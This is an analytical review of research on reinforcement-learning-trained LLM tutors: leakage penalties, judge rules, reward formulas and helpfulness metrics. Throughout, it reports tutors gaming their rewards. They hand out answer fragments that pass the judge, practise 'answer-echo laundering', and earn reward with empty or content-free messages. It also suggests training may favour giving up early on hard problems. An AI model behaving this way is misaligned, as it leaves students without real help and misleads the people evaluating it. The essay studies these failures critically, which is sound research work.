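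*Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning* (Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle, 2005) gives an example of funnelling from an eighth-grade class. The teacher asked for the slope of the line through (0, 0) and (4, 1), and nobody replied. The teacher then asked for the rise, pointing out that the line went from 0 up to 1, and the students said 1. Next the teacher asked for the run from 0 to 4, and they said 4. Finally, the students and teacher said "0.25" together. The students had produced every number, but they hadn't needed to know what a slope is or which number to divide by the other.

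Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle then rewrote the scene to show focusing. In their version, the teacher asks what the students think of when they hear "slope". The students recall measuring two flights of stairs at school and dividing the height of a step by its depth. When they return to the line, one student says its slope is 4. Another objects that a step as high as it is deep has a slope of 1, and this line is less steep than that. The real students may have had the same confusion about which way to divide, but their teacher's questions would have hidden it.

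A tutor that only asks questions can still do most of the student's thinking. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say their tutor uses Socratic questioning. *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems* (2022), which they cite, compares its method to funnelling.

The 2026 rule catches some funnelling, including the slope lesson, because the teacher named the rise before any student had attempted anything. But funnelling is a pattern across several messages, and the judge must quote a single message. Macina and colleagues print a borderline case, a dialogue meant to show their trained tutor asking guiding questions. The student has to continue a sequence that starts 2, 6 and triples each time. The student supplies every step, but the tutor chooses them all by asking for the second term, then for the rule stated in the problem, then what to do to 6 to find the third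 term.

Whether a series of questions is funnelling can also depend on what happens later. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle allow that the slope questions could count as scaffolding if the teacher explained why they were the right ones to ask and withdrew them over time, until students asked them unprompted. A judge that reads a single dialogue can't tell whether that will happen.

Trained people find the boundary difficult too. For *Computationally Identifying Funneling and Focusing Questions in Classroom Discourse*, Alic, Demszky and colleagues (2022) recruited raters with experience of teaching and classroom observation to label 2,348 exchanges from fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons, with three raters per exchange. When the teacher had asked a relevant question, the raters' agreement on whether it was funnelling or focusing was 0.318, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.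 Alic and colleagues note that agreement is no higher with established classroom observation schemes. The raters saw only a few lines at a time, so a judge model that sees the whole dialogue has more context. Still, its verdict on a borderline question is one defensible reading among several, and reinforcement learning will train the tutor towards that reading.

### A "good example" with the wrong answer

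One dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as a good example is hard to classify under either rule. It comes from the tutor trained with λ = 0.75. In the problem, a student using a calculator pressed √x by mistake instead of x² and got 9, and the task is to find what the answer should have been.

The tutor asks what the student can infer from the 9 about the number originally entered, and the simulated student replies that it must be a perfect square. The tutor then says that the number must be 9² and asks the student to calculate it. When the student says 81, the tutor confirms this, adding that the correct answer "would have been 81". It then says "we're not giving the answer away" and asks what the answer should have been. The student says 81 again, and the tutor congratulates them on working it out on their own.

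However, 81 is wrong. If x is the number entered, then

$$\sqrt{x} = 9 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 81 \;\Rightarrow\; x^2 = 81^2 = 6561$$

The tutor found the number entered but never squared it. In their last message, the student describes this mistake exactly, giving the answer as "the original number they entered".

Under the 2025 leakage rule, the dialogue probably passes. The tutor didn't give an answer in its first message, and it spread the steps over several messages, each of which the student replied to. A strict judge might object that the tutor supplied a key step, 9². Neither the leakage instructions nor the separate ones about the tutor's manner make the wrong answer grounds for rejection. The leakage instructions include the conversation but not the correct answer, so the judge would have to solve the problem itself to notice the mistake.

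The 2026 judge does receive the correct answer, 6561, but this makes the dialogue look less like leakage. If 81 had been correct, "9²" would have been the final answer in another form, and the judge should have rejected the dialogue because the tutor wrote it first. Because the tutor was mistaken, 9² is only an intermediate step, and the tutor supplied it after the student had made a start, so it is closer to a permitted hint.

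The dialogue would still fail under the 2026 reward, because Macina and colleagues also check correctness with separate instructions. The judge must reject a dialogue if the tutor says something false or never addresses a student's mistake. The same instructions forbid "dictated speech", which means asking the student to repeat something the tutor has supplied, as this tutor did with 81.

In the 2025 reward, only the success term discourages the wrong answer, 81. If the student gave that answer in all eight attempts, an accepted dialogue would earn 0, ignoring the small formatting terms. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also include a bad example on the same problem, in which DeepSeek V3 works through the whole solution and reaches the correct answer, 6561. If the student copied that answer every time and the judge rejected the dialogue, it would earn 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 with λ = 0.75, more than the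 good example. With λ = 1.5, it would earn −0.5, and training would favour the tutor that taught the wrong answer.

### Help that stays just inside the rule

A tutor rewarded for student success earns more reward by revealing as much of the answer as the judge will accept. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with low penalties often stated solutions outright or used answer fragments such as "2+3=?". If the answer is 5, a student can reply correctly to that fragment without understanding anything about the original problem.

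The equivalent in the bracket problem is "What is 21 divided by 3?" Suppose the judge accepts this fragment and the student then gets all eight answers right, compared with six out of eight after being asked what else the 3 multiplies. The reward is 1.00 for the fragment and 0.75 for the better question. Raising λ doesn't change these rewards, because neither dialogue incurs the penalty. Only a change to the rule or to the test of success would remove the fragment's advantage. A keyword list would miss the fragment because it never mentions 7.

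The tutor can also tell the student the answer and have them repeat it, which Macina and colleagues call "answer-echo laundering". In the 2025 set-up, the student can still see the tutor's messages in the final test, so repeating the answer probably adds little to the success term. But it might help with the judge, which looks for signs that the student took part. Repetition matters more in the 2026 set-up, where the final test hides the tutor's messages and keeps the student's. Information from the tutor is then available in the test only if it appears in the student's messages, and dictating it is a quick way to put it there.

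The 2026 leakage rule covers a tutor that states the final answer and then asks the student to repeat it. The ban on dictated speech extends this to other material, such as a formula the tutor supplies and asks the student to write out. Macina and colleagues also read conversations themselves and had an independent judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. These checks make sense because a tutor can learn shortcuts during training that nobody thought to prohibit.

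### One model, three leakage rates

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the answer in 29.3% of dialogues in the 2025 test and in 92.9% in the 2026 test (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 95.1%). Chance in the choice of problems can't explain this difference. Macina and colleagues use the name TutorRL-7B for the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained from this model. It leaked the answer in 82.8% of dialogues in the 2026 test (95% confidence interval 79.4% to 86.0%).

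In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested both models with a narrower definition of leakage. They separated dialogues in which the tutor revealed the final answer from those in which the student reached it first. A program searched each message for the digits of the answer, and a judge model decided whether a match was a real disclosure. The figures here come from their basic simulated student, which was instructed to get the answer from the tutor but often solved the problem by following the tutor's hints.

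| | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Macina and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as leakage | Full answer upfront, or key steps without student involvement | Answer, method or complete path given too early, even in a question | Tutor reveals the final answer |
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Digit search, then Llama-3.1-70B |
| Test problems | 500 from BigMath | 494 from BigMath | 240 from GSM8K |
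| Does the tutor receive the correct answer? | No | No | Yes |
| Leakage, untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 92.9% | 14% |
| Leakage, tutor trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | 5.4% to 25.1%, for λ from 0.5 to 1.5 | 82.8% | 17% |

The first two studies used the same student model and drew on the same source of problems, but much else differed:

- **Judge:** Macina and colleagues used a different model and gave it the problem and the correct answer along with the dialogue.
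- **Rule:** their training rule prohibits more kinds of help, and they appear to have used it in the test as well.
- **Prompts:** their tutor instructions add a ban on naming the method early, and the trained 2025 tutor had never practised with these instructions.
- **Set-up:** their dialogues could run to 22 turns rather than 16, and the student always opened with thoughts or questions, whereas the tutor had opened half of the 2025 dialogues.

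The stricter rule could account for much of the gap, since a general assistant often begins by naming a method. But a more capable judge that has the correct answer might find more leaks under either rule, and longer dialogues give a tutor more chances to leak. Neither study scored the same dialogues under both rules, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed. Researchers could measure this by scoring one set of dialogues with each combination of judge and rule, then generating new dialogues with the other prompts and turn limit.

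Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model with no training as a tutor, leaked the answer in only 9% of dialogues under the 2026 measurement. The measurement is therefore not so strict that every tutor fails it, and the 2025 tutor's high rate reflects something about how it teaches, at least under unfamiliar instructions.

Even the apparent effect of training depends on how leakage is measured. In the 2025 test, training with λ = 0.75 cut leakage by nearly two-thirds. Macina and colleagues found a drop of only about a tenth, though they don't say which penalty weight their copy of the tutor was trained with. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the trained tutor leaked slightly more often than the untrained model (17% compared with 14%), but with 240 problems that difference could easily be chance. One explanation is that the tutor learned to avoid what its own judge rejected and otherwise changed much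 less.

Zhao and colleagues separately counted how often students reached the answer, which helps show whether a tutor with a low leakage rate is still helping. A tutor that asked only empty questions would also have a low leakage rate, but fewer of its students should reach the answer. The student reached the answer before the tutor revealed it in 61% of dialogues with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 66% with the trained tutor. Qwen2.5-32B revealed the answer in only 4% of dialogues, and its student reached it in 75%, so it wasn't keeping leakage low just by withholding help.

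But this count can't distinguish focusing from funnelling. A student who replies "7" to "What is 21 divided by 3?" counts as having reached the answer, just like one who spotted the mistake in the bracket. The count also depends on the student's ability. With the untrained 7B tutor, the student reached the answer in 47% of dialogues on the hardest problems and 78% on the easiest. Each dialogue stops as soon as either side gives the answer, so a stronger student leaves the tutor fewer chances to leak and can make the same tutor look more restrained.

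## A disclosure penalty in a children's science tutor

A program can search a maths tutor's messages for the digits of the answer, but the answer to a question such as "Why does a cold glass get wet on the outside?" isn't a number. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published HeuristicEdu, a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children, for which they looked for scientific terms instead. They penalised the tutor in training for disclosing the terms a child was meant to work towards, and they also measured leakage by keywords. Their best tutor was one trained without the penalty, and it leaked less than the penalised one. In the sweep by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, by contrast, a penalty had reduced leakage.

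Wang and colleagues built HeuristicEdu from Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained the model to imitate 797 dialogues about children's science questions, which they had reconstructed from a live teaching platform. They then trained it further with GRPO.

### The reward

The reward has three terms:

$$R = \alpha R_{cog} + \beta R_{eng} - \gamma R_{dir}$$

$R_{cog}$ rewards cognitive depth, or how much thinking the tutor asks of the child, and $R_{eng}$ rewards engaging the child's curiosity. $R_{dir}$ measures directness, and γ sets the size of the penalty for it. A correction to $R_{dir}$ exempts terms that the child used first, since a tutor that repeats a child's own word hasn't disclosed anything.

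Here is an invented example, in which directness is simply the share of a question's key terms that appear in the reply. Suppose the key terms for the wet glass are "condensation", "water vapour", "droplets" and "cooling". A child asks where the droplets on the glass come from. The tutor replies, "Those droplets were water vapour in the air a moment ago. What do you think the cold glass did to it?" The reply contains two of the four terms, but the child had already said "droplets", so only one counts:

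$$R_{dir} = \frac{2 - 1}{4} = 0.25$$

With γ = 0.2, the reply loses 0.05, rather than the 0.10 it would lose without the correction. Either amount could matter in group-relative training if the replies in the group score about the same for depth and engagement.

Unlike the reward in the λ sweep, this one has no term for the student's success. The tutor earns no direct reward when the child gets the answer, so it has much less incentive to give the answer away. That could explain why leakage fell even without a penalty, and why a penalty made less difference here than in the sweep.

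### Thirty test questions

Wang and colleagues tested their tutors with a simulated child on 30 questions they had kept out of training. They counted a dialogue as a success if the child reached the concept unaided, and a dialogue with any leakage could not be a success. Subtracting the successes and the dialogues with leakage from the total therefore gives the number with neither outcome.

| Tutor | Child reached the concept unaided | Tutor leaked | Neither |
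|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 15 (50.0%) | 8 (26.7%) | 7 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 19 (63.3%) | 4 (13.3%) | 7 |
| GRPO with γ = 0.2 | 13 (43.3%) | 7 (23.3%) | 10 |
| Prompted, with term constraints | 12 (40.0%) | 2 (6.7%) | 16 |
| Qwen 72B, no tutor training | 0 (0%) | 29 (96.7%) | 1 |

The dialogues in the last column are close to withholding.

GRPO without the penalty produced four more successes than supervised training alone, and four fewer leaks. The number of dialogues with neither outcome stayed at seven. The improvement in success may therefore be the drop in leakage counted a second time. If the tutor had merely stopped naming the concept in four dialogues where the child was about to reach it anyway, the table would look the same. (Wang and colleagues' headline comparison is more flattering, because it starts from a baseline with 30.0% success and 30.0% leakage.)

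The penalised tutor had six fewer successes than the unpenalised one. It leaked the answer in three more dialogues, and a dialogue with a leak cannot count as a success. It also had three more dialogues in which it neither leaked nor got the child to the concept. On these figures, the penalty made both kinds of failure more common.

### Does the penalty remove useful hints?

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that scientific vocabulary also serves as hints. "Water vapour" gives away part of the explanation of the wet glass, but the term also helps the child know what to think about. A tutor that learns to avoid such terms loses some of its best hints. They also argue that the penalty works against the engagement term during training.

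Their first point could explain why fewer children reached the concept, but it explains the leakage less easily. If the penalty had suppressed scientific terms, a count of those terms should have fallen, but it rose from four dialogues to seven. A training penalty usually improves what it measures, even if it damages something else. The explanation could still hold if the tutor avoided the terms early on, left the child stuck and then used them. Anyone with the transcripts could check this by counting the terms in each message and noting when the leaks occurred.

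The hints may be disappearing because GRPO penalises a low-scoring reply as a whole. If the reply about water vapour scores below average, its closing question also becomes less likely, although nothing was wrong with the question. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found this kind of side effect in models learning to solve maths problems. They applied a single GRPO update for one problem at a time and compared how likely the correct solutions were before and after. Some became hardly more likely and some became less likely, mostly when the wrong solutions in the group were nearly right and so shared many steps with the correct ones. Softening the penalty on the shared steps improved results in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but removing all penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%.

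The same idea suggests an experiment in which the science tutor's penalty applies only to the words that disclose a key term. If success recovers, the original penalty had lowered it by suppressing good questions that appeared beside a key term. If success stays low, the child probably needed the terms themselves.

A study with real children gives some reason to doubt that children need scientific terms early. Brown and Ryoo randomly assigned 49 fifth-graders in Oakland, California, to two versions of a four-hour web lesson on photosynthesis. One explained the ideas in everyday language before introducing the scientific terms, while the other used the terms from the start. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Quick Review of the Article “Teaching Science as a Language”* (2008), the children who got everyday language first scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on a test that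 used scientific language. They took the test right after the lesson, so the result doesn't show that they remembered more later. The lesson also explained the ideas in plain words, which a tutor trained not to disclose the concept may not do. Still, avoiding the terms at first needn't harm a child's understanding if the tutor can convey the idea another way.

To test whether the penalty conflicts with the engagement reward, researchers could train tutors with and without each term, keeping everything else the same. If this conflict is the problem, the penalty should do little harm when β is 0. Summing the rewards could also be the problem, since *GDPO* (2026) shows that doing so before comparing rollouts can hide differences between combinations of rewards. Researchers could test this by normalising each term separately.

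### How much the comparison can bear

Each of these explanations assumes that the penalty really did harm, and the evidence for that is thin. The two tutors differ by only six successes and three leaks out of 30 dialogues each. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson intervals, among other methods, for tests this small, because the usual formula tends to give error bars that are too narrow. The 95% Wilson interval is 46% to 78% for 19 successes out of 30, and 27% to 61% for 13 out of 30. For leakage, the intervals are 5% to 30% without the penalty and 12% to 41% with it. If the true success rates were 63% and 43%, a test would need around 95 questions per tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

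Both tutors answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could reveal a difference even though the intervals overlap. It would need the results for each question, because the totals alone don't show how often the tutors' outcomes differed. If they differed on only six questions and the unpenalised tutor did better on all six, chance would produce a result this lopsided about 3% of the time. If they differed on ten and it did better on eight, the figure would be 11%.

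Repeating a test can also change its result. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models repeatedly on maths benchmarks, including one with 30 questions, changing only the random seed. The standard deviations of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points and were largest on the small benchmarks. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Tutoring dialogues have more sources of random variation than maths solutions, since the simulated child's replies vary too. Averaging test runs would not account for variation between training runs.

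Wang and colleagues' inconsistent reporting adds to the doubt. They state in a figure caption that the penalty reduced leakage, but their results table shows leakage at 23.3% with the penalty and 13.3% without it.

There is a further conflict with their search for good reward weights. They tried nine combinations of α, β and γ, and gave each a score equal to its success rate minus half its leakage rate. Every combination with γ of at least 0.20 and β of at most 0.40 scored below zero. The penalised tutor in the main results falls in that range, yet its score is

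$$0.433 - 0.5 \times 0.233 = 0.317$$

That is also higher than the best score in the whole search, 0.217, which came from γ = 0.10 and β = 0.80. This combination had 40.0% success, which implies that it leaked in about 37% of dialogues. It scored below the model before any reinforcement learning (0.367). The search may have used shorter training runs, or results may vary this much from run to run. Either way, the two sets of results are hard to combine.

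Wang and colleagues treat the search only as evidence that a high engagement weight helps and that larger penalties are unstable. But the results don't fit very well with their idea that the two terms conflict. If engagement and the penalty conflicted, lowering the engagement weight should ease the conflict, yet the combinations they single out as scoring below zero have a high penalty and a low engagement weight. A simpler reading is that the penalty dominated the reward when little else balanced it.

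The simulated child is another weak point. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones, turn by turn, in maths dialogues from an online learning platform. GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a student with instructions adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, agreed with the real student in whether the answer was correct 59% of the time. When the real student made a mistake, the model made the same one in only 2% of cases. Wang and colleagues cite this work, and the similarity score in their own check was 0.449, which doesn't suggest a close match. A language model playing a child presumably knows about condensation already, so it may produce the word after a vague hint that wouldn't help a seven-year-old.

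### Counting keywords

The keyword measure also fails when the tutor gives the answer in other words. Suppose the tutor says, "There's invisible water in the air, and the cold glass turns it back into liquid." This fully explains the wet glass but contains none of the four key terms, so its directness in the example above would be 0. The more helpful reply, which mentioned water vapour and then asked a question, scored 0.25.

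Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, checked how often such a measure agrees with the people receiving the hints. They gave 41 adults short science questions with hints written by a language model, and asked after each question whether the hints had given the answer away. Across 1,149 hints, participants agreed with 83% of the flags raised by a search for the exact answer, but the search found only 7.5% of the hints they considered giveaways. Some misses were trivial, such as "capillaries" for "capillary", but others were not. For example, one question asked which atom the Bohr model works for, and the hint was that it is the first element on the periodic table.

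Chinese words don't change form in the plural, so the trivial misses should matter less for HeuristicEdu, but the paraphrases would matter just as much. The judge model that Jangra and Muresan tried found only 18% of the giveaways, and participants disagreed with most of its flags, so using a judge model wouldn't be an easy fix.

Searching for the answer can also flag hints that don't give it away, since a 7 in a hint may have nothing to do with the answer 7. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports that about 8% of one tutor model's maths hints and 2% of another's contained the answer word for word, but that some of these matches were false alarms.

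If a keyword count misses most leaks, HeuristicEdu's true leakage rates could be well above those in the table. The comparison between the two tutors might still hold if the count missed the same share of leaks for both. But a penalty on key terms can train a tutor to disclose the concept in other words. The count would then miss a larger share of the penalised tutor's leaks, and the real gap between the tutors would be larger than the measured one.

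### Restricting words when the tutor answers

The prompted tutor in the table had explicit constraints on which terms it could use. It leaked in only two dialogues, fewer than any of the trained tutors, so restricting vocabulary can work. A constraint in the prompt limits only what the model writes in the current conversation, whereas a penalty in training changes the model and can affect phrases and questions that merely appeared alongside the penalised words. The model also has to learn the restriction from many scored replies instead of being given it in a prompt.

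The constraint had a drawback, though. In 16 of the 30 dialogues, the prompted tutor neither leaked the answer nor helped the child reach the concept, compared with seven for the tutor trained without the penalty. Ahtisham and colleagues' instruction not to give the answer had a similar drawback.

The prompted tutor and the penalised one differ in more than the constraint, so the table can't show whether a constraint is better than a penalty. A fairer test would add the same constraint to the tutor trained without the penalty. That tutor has already learned to ask questions that often lead the child to the concept, and it might still do so without the forbidden terms. If it began to stall as often as the prompted tutor did, that would be much better evidence that the terms were useful as hints.

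## How helpfulness is scored and why a silent tutor can pass

A leakage rate doesn't measure whether a tutor leaves students stuck, as the science tutor with restricted vocabulary often did, so researchers often report a helpfulness score too. But in two of the main maths experiments, the judge used for that score mostly checks the tutor's manner, so a polite tutor that teaches nothing can pass.

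### What the judge checks

The helpfulness judge used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues mainly checks for faults in the tutor's manner, such as overlong messages. The opening line of its instructions mentions educational effectiveness, but the rules that follow don't define it or require the judge to check whether the student understood more at the end than at the start.

A judge that generalises from the sample verdicts may also come to prefer questions to information. In the accepted dialogue, a student doesn't follow one step of a solution. The tutor asks which part is confusing, the student says it is simplifying the fraction, and the sample ends with the tutor asking whether they remember how to reduce fractions. In a rejected dialogue, the tutor explains how to divide the top and bottom by their greatest common divisor and reduces 12/16 to 3/4. The stated reason for rejecting it is length,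 which is fair, but only the rejected tutor tells the student how to simplify a fraction.

A tutor that asks "What do you think you should do next?" can pass and avoid the penalty, although one that sends nothing would fail because the judge must also reject empty messages. Only the success term then rewards a useful hint more than that question, which is consistent with the poor student results in the run without that term.

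On the hardest problems, even the success term may not distinguish a tutor that keeps trying from one that gives up. On most of the training problems, the student model succeeds less than 10% of the time when working alone. Suppose the student fails all eight attempts after every dialogue in a group, and the judge accepts every dialogue. All eight success rates are 0, so only the formatting terms can differ, including the bonus of 0.1 for ending before the turn limit. If one tutor asks a polite question and ends the conversation while the other seven keep trying until the limit, the one that gave up gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38.

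Training would then push the tutor towards giving up on the problems where the student most needs help. This follows from the formula, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't report it. The judge might reject some abrupt endings as unnatural, and the other formatting terms would make the effect harder to detect. If the effect is large enough to matter, we would expect trained tutors to end dialogues on hard problems unusually early.

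### Low leakage from empty messages

Macina and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model not trained as a tutor. It leaked the answer in 17% of dialogues, while the tutor they trained from it did so in 31%, so by leakage alone, training had made the model worse.

But 70% of the untrained model's messages were empty. The length limit on each message included the model's private reasoning, and the model often reached it before writing anything the student could see. Macina and colleagues point out that an empty message can't leak the answer, and they mark the 17% as unreliable. The 9B model had the same problem to a lesser degree.

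| Tutor | Empty messages | Visible messages per dialogue | Leakage (% of dialogues) | Leaking dialogues per 100 visible messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 70.0% | 1.3 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
| 4B, trained | 3.7% | 7.9 | 30.6 | 3.9 |
| 9B, untrained | 19.5% | 3.8 | 22.7 | 5.9 |
| 9B, trained | 2.1% | 7.7 | 25.3 | 3.3 |

The last column divides the leakage rate by the number of visible messages. The trained 4B tutor leaked in more dialogues because it said about six times as much, but its leakage rate per visible message was less than a third as high. This figure is rough because a dialogue counts once no matter how many leaks it contains.

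A technical fault caused the empty messages, not a tendency to withhold. The leakage judge would probably have given a similar verdict if the tutor had written "Keep going!" each time. Macina and colleagues report the share of empty messages, which exposes the fault but would miss a tutor that only sent encouragement.

### Credit for the student's own work

Students can make progress alone, so a tutor that does nothing can still earn reward when helpfulness is measured by student progress. Macina and colleagues saw "plateaus of no activity" during development, in which tutors could earn reward this way while sending messages without content.

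This can happen because the student model keeps writing as the conversation goes on, and it can still read its own messages during the final test, which uses a new version of the problem. Notes from a second or third attempt may help even if the tutor contributed nothing.

The untrained 4B model gives a rough idea of how much a student improves unaided. Most of its messages were empty, yet its student still achieved a gain of 0.10, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect result afterwards. The gain with the trained 4B tutor was 0.25. Some of the 0.10 may have come from the few messages that weren't empty, so it isn't a clean estimate. But two models that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues produced gains of only 0.13 and 0.14, and Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain in their tests comes from the student's own attempts.

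A dummy tutor that answers every message with "Go on" would give a better estimate, and its gain could serve as the baseline for the other tutors. Subtracting that baseline from every reward wouldn't change group-relative training, though. Training already favours a useful hint over "Go on" when both appear in the same group and the hint works. But when all the rollouts in a group are empty, they differ mainly in how lucky the student was, and training has no better behaviour to reinforce. This may be why the inactivity appeared as plateaus.

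Macina and colleagues address some of this with a gate, a pass-or-fail condition that a dialogue must meet before its other rewards count. The judge that checks the tutor's statements for mistakes must also reject incomplete responses, phrases repeated across three or more messages, and dialogues in which the tutor never engages with the problem. A tutor that asked "What do you think you should do next?" in three messages would fail. A rejected dialogue earns −0.2.

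A silent tutor could pass by varying its wording and mentioning the equation. The judge's instructions exclude teaching style, hint strength and pacing from its decision, so a tutor can engage with the problem without giving a useful hint. A gate that required the student to finish the problem would be harder to pass this way.

### Rewarding a tutor for planning to teach

In PedagogicalRL-Thinking, the method of Lee and colleagues, the reward for good teaching plans is an extra term in the formula of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with λ = 0.75:

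$$r = r_{sol} + (r_{ped} - 1) \times 0.75 + (r_{think} - 0.6) \times 0.3$$

A judge model scores the tutor's reasoning from 0 to 1 ($r_{think}$), based on whether it addresses the student's level and likely misconceptions, plans a strategy, connects the relevant concepts, and focuses on the student's understanding instead of just solving the problem. A score above 0.6 adds up to 0.12 to the reward, and a score below 0.6 subtracts up to 0.18. For comparison, one more correct answer out of eight adds 0.125.

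The student never sees the reasoning that earns this bonus. A tutor that plans an excellent hint but then sends a question with no useful content still gets the full bonus, and only the success term lowers its reward. The bonus helps if good plans lead to good messages, which is plausible but needs testing.

Lee and colleagues trained tutors with and without the planning reward, using either an ordinary tutoring prompt or one that followed the mathematician George Pólya's four steps for solving a problem: understand it, devise a plan, carry it out and look back.

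| Variant | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leakage (% of responses) | Judged helpful (% of responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NoThink" baseline | 12.0 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 28.1 | 18.0 | 73.0 |
| Ordinary prompt, planning reward | 28.4 | 18.2 | 76.4 |
| Pólya prompt | 27.5 | 21.4 | 76.6 |
| Pólya prompt, planning reward | 29.4 | 17.2 | 77.6 |

The planning reward barely changed gain or leakage under the ordinary prompt. Under the Pólya prompt, it raised the gain by 1.9 points and cut leakage by 4.2. The evidence that the reward and the prompt work best together is weak, because it comes from 500 test problems and a single result for each variant.

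Helpfulness rose more than the other measures, from 73.0% to 77.6% between the simplest trained variant and the full method. But GPT-4o-mini judged it in both training and testing, so the tutors may partly have learned to give responses that this model scores highly. Higher helpfulness scores also didn't always come with better student results. Switching from the ordinary prompt to the Pólya prompt, without the planning reward, raised helpfulness by 3.6 points, but leakage also rose by 3.4 points and the student's gain fell slightly.

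The large jump in the table from the "NoThink" baseline to the other rows doesn't measure the effect of training. Lee and colleagues attribute it to private reasoning, but the baseline also uses a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, while the other rows use an 8B reasoning model. They list the baseline among the trained models, yet give its reward as "None". Its gain of 12.0 points and leakage of 30.0% are close to what Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B before training (11.3 points and 29.3%), so the baseline may be the untrained model.

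If so, the comparison combines the effects of a new base model, private reasoning and reinforcement learning. Training alone could account for much of the difference in student success. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same λ and no private planning, the gain rose to 25.3 points.

### When the helpful tutor is the one that doesn't help

The helpfulness score is hardest to believe for the general models that Lee and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 never leaked the answer and raised the student's solve rate by 29 points with the ordinary prompt and 34 with the Pólya prompt, but the judge rated only 50% and 44% of its responses helpful. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro barely improved the student's results and often leaked the answer, yet the judge rated 61% of its responses helpful.

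A tutor can score high on helpfulness and also produce large student gains. DeepSeek-V3.2 with the Pólya prompt had both the largest gain (39 points) and the highest helpfulness (82%). Across the eight results for the four general models, the correlation between gain and helpfulness is about 0.33, which is weak and based on very few models.

The mismatch may come from the judge's instructions. Lee and colleagues describe helpfulness as meaningful educational guidance, and in a diagram they define it as how much the tutor helps the student progress. But the instructions they print are a shortened version of the style check by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with the same grounds for rejection. If GPT-5.2 tended to write long messages, the judge could have rejected half of them for length even though they helped.

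Message length can't explain every low score. The baseline's visible messages averaged 98 words and the judge rated 18% of its responses helpful, while the Pólya variants averaged 92 to 95 words and the judge rated about 77% of their responses helpful. The judge gives a reason with each verdict, so counting those reasons would show what the percentages measure. Without that count, GPT-5.2's low score is poor evidence that it was withholding help.

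Human raters would not necessarily resolve the uncertainty. *ExplainRoute* (2026), which audits programming tutors designed not to give answers, compares an AI judge's ratings with those of three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course, who scored 200 responses with the same five-part rubric. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.57, and the teaching assistants' scores were 0.27 points higher on average. Agreement among the teaching assistants was only fair. They and the AI judge broadly agreed about which versions of the tutor were better, so a ranking is probably safer than an absolute claim, such as that half of a tutor's responses are helpful.

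### Who should get the answer

A judge could also assess whether a particular student should get the answer, given the gaps in their knowledge. *SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for that question. It contains 1,786 linear algebra problems and a graph of 211 concepts that shows which concepts a student must learn before others. Removing concepts from the graph creates simulated students with different gaps, giving 9,087 student-problem pairs.

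If $\text{Req}(q)$ is the set of concepts needed for question $q$, including their prerequisites, and $s$ is the set the student has mastered, the rule is

$$g(q, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{Req}(q) \subseteq s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When $g$ is 1, the student has every concept they need, and the tutor counts as helpful if it attempts to give the solution. When $g$ is 0, the student lacks at least one needed concept, and giving the solution counts as unsafe. The tutor should instead ask about a missing concept that the student is ready to learn, meaning they have mastered its immediate prerequisites.

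Suppose that solving 3(x − 2) = 15 needs multiplication, then expanding brackets, then solving equations, and that the student has mastered only multiplication. The tutor should ask about expanding brackets. "What else in the bracket does the 3 multiply?" meets this requirement. "What is 3 times 7?" fails because it targets something the student already knows, and "What do you think you should do next?" fails because it targets no concept. Unlike the style check, this rule distinguishes an empty question from a good one.

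However, it does so by topic, not by effect on the student. "What do you know about brackets?" would probably pass too, although it might not help a student who knows nothing about them.

The results show that a safety score can be misleading when read alone. A tutor that always withholds the solution scores 100% for safety and 0% for helpfulness, and one that always gives it scores the reverse. Any tutor that ignores what the student knows should therefore have scores that add up to about 100. Subtracting 100 from the sum gives a rough measure of how well the tutor adapts to the student.

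| Model | Safety: withheld the solution when it should (%) | Helpfulness: gave it when allowed (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 99.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.9 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| SocraticLM-8B | 4.8 | 98.1 | 2.9 |

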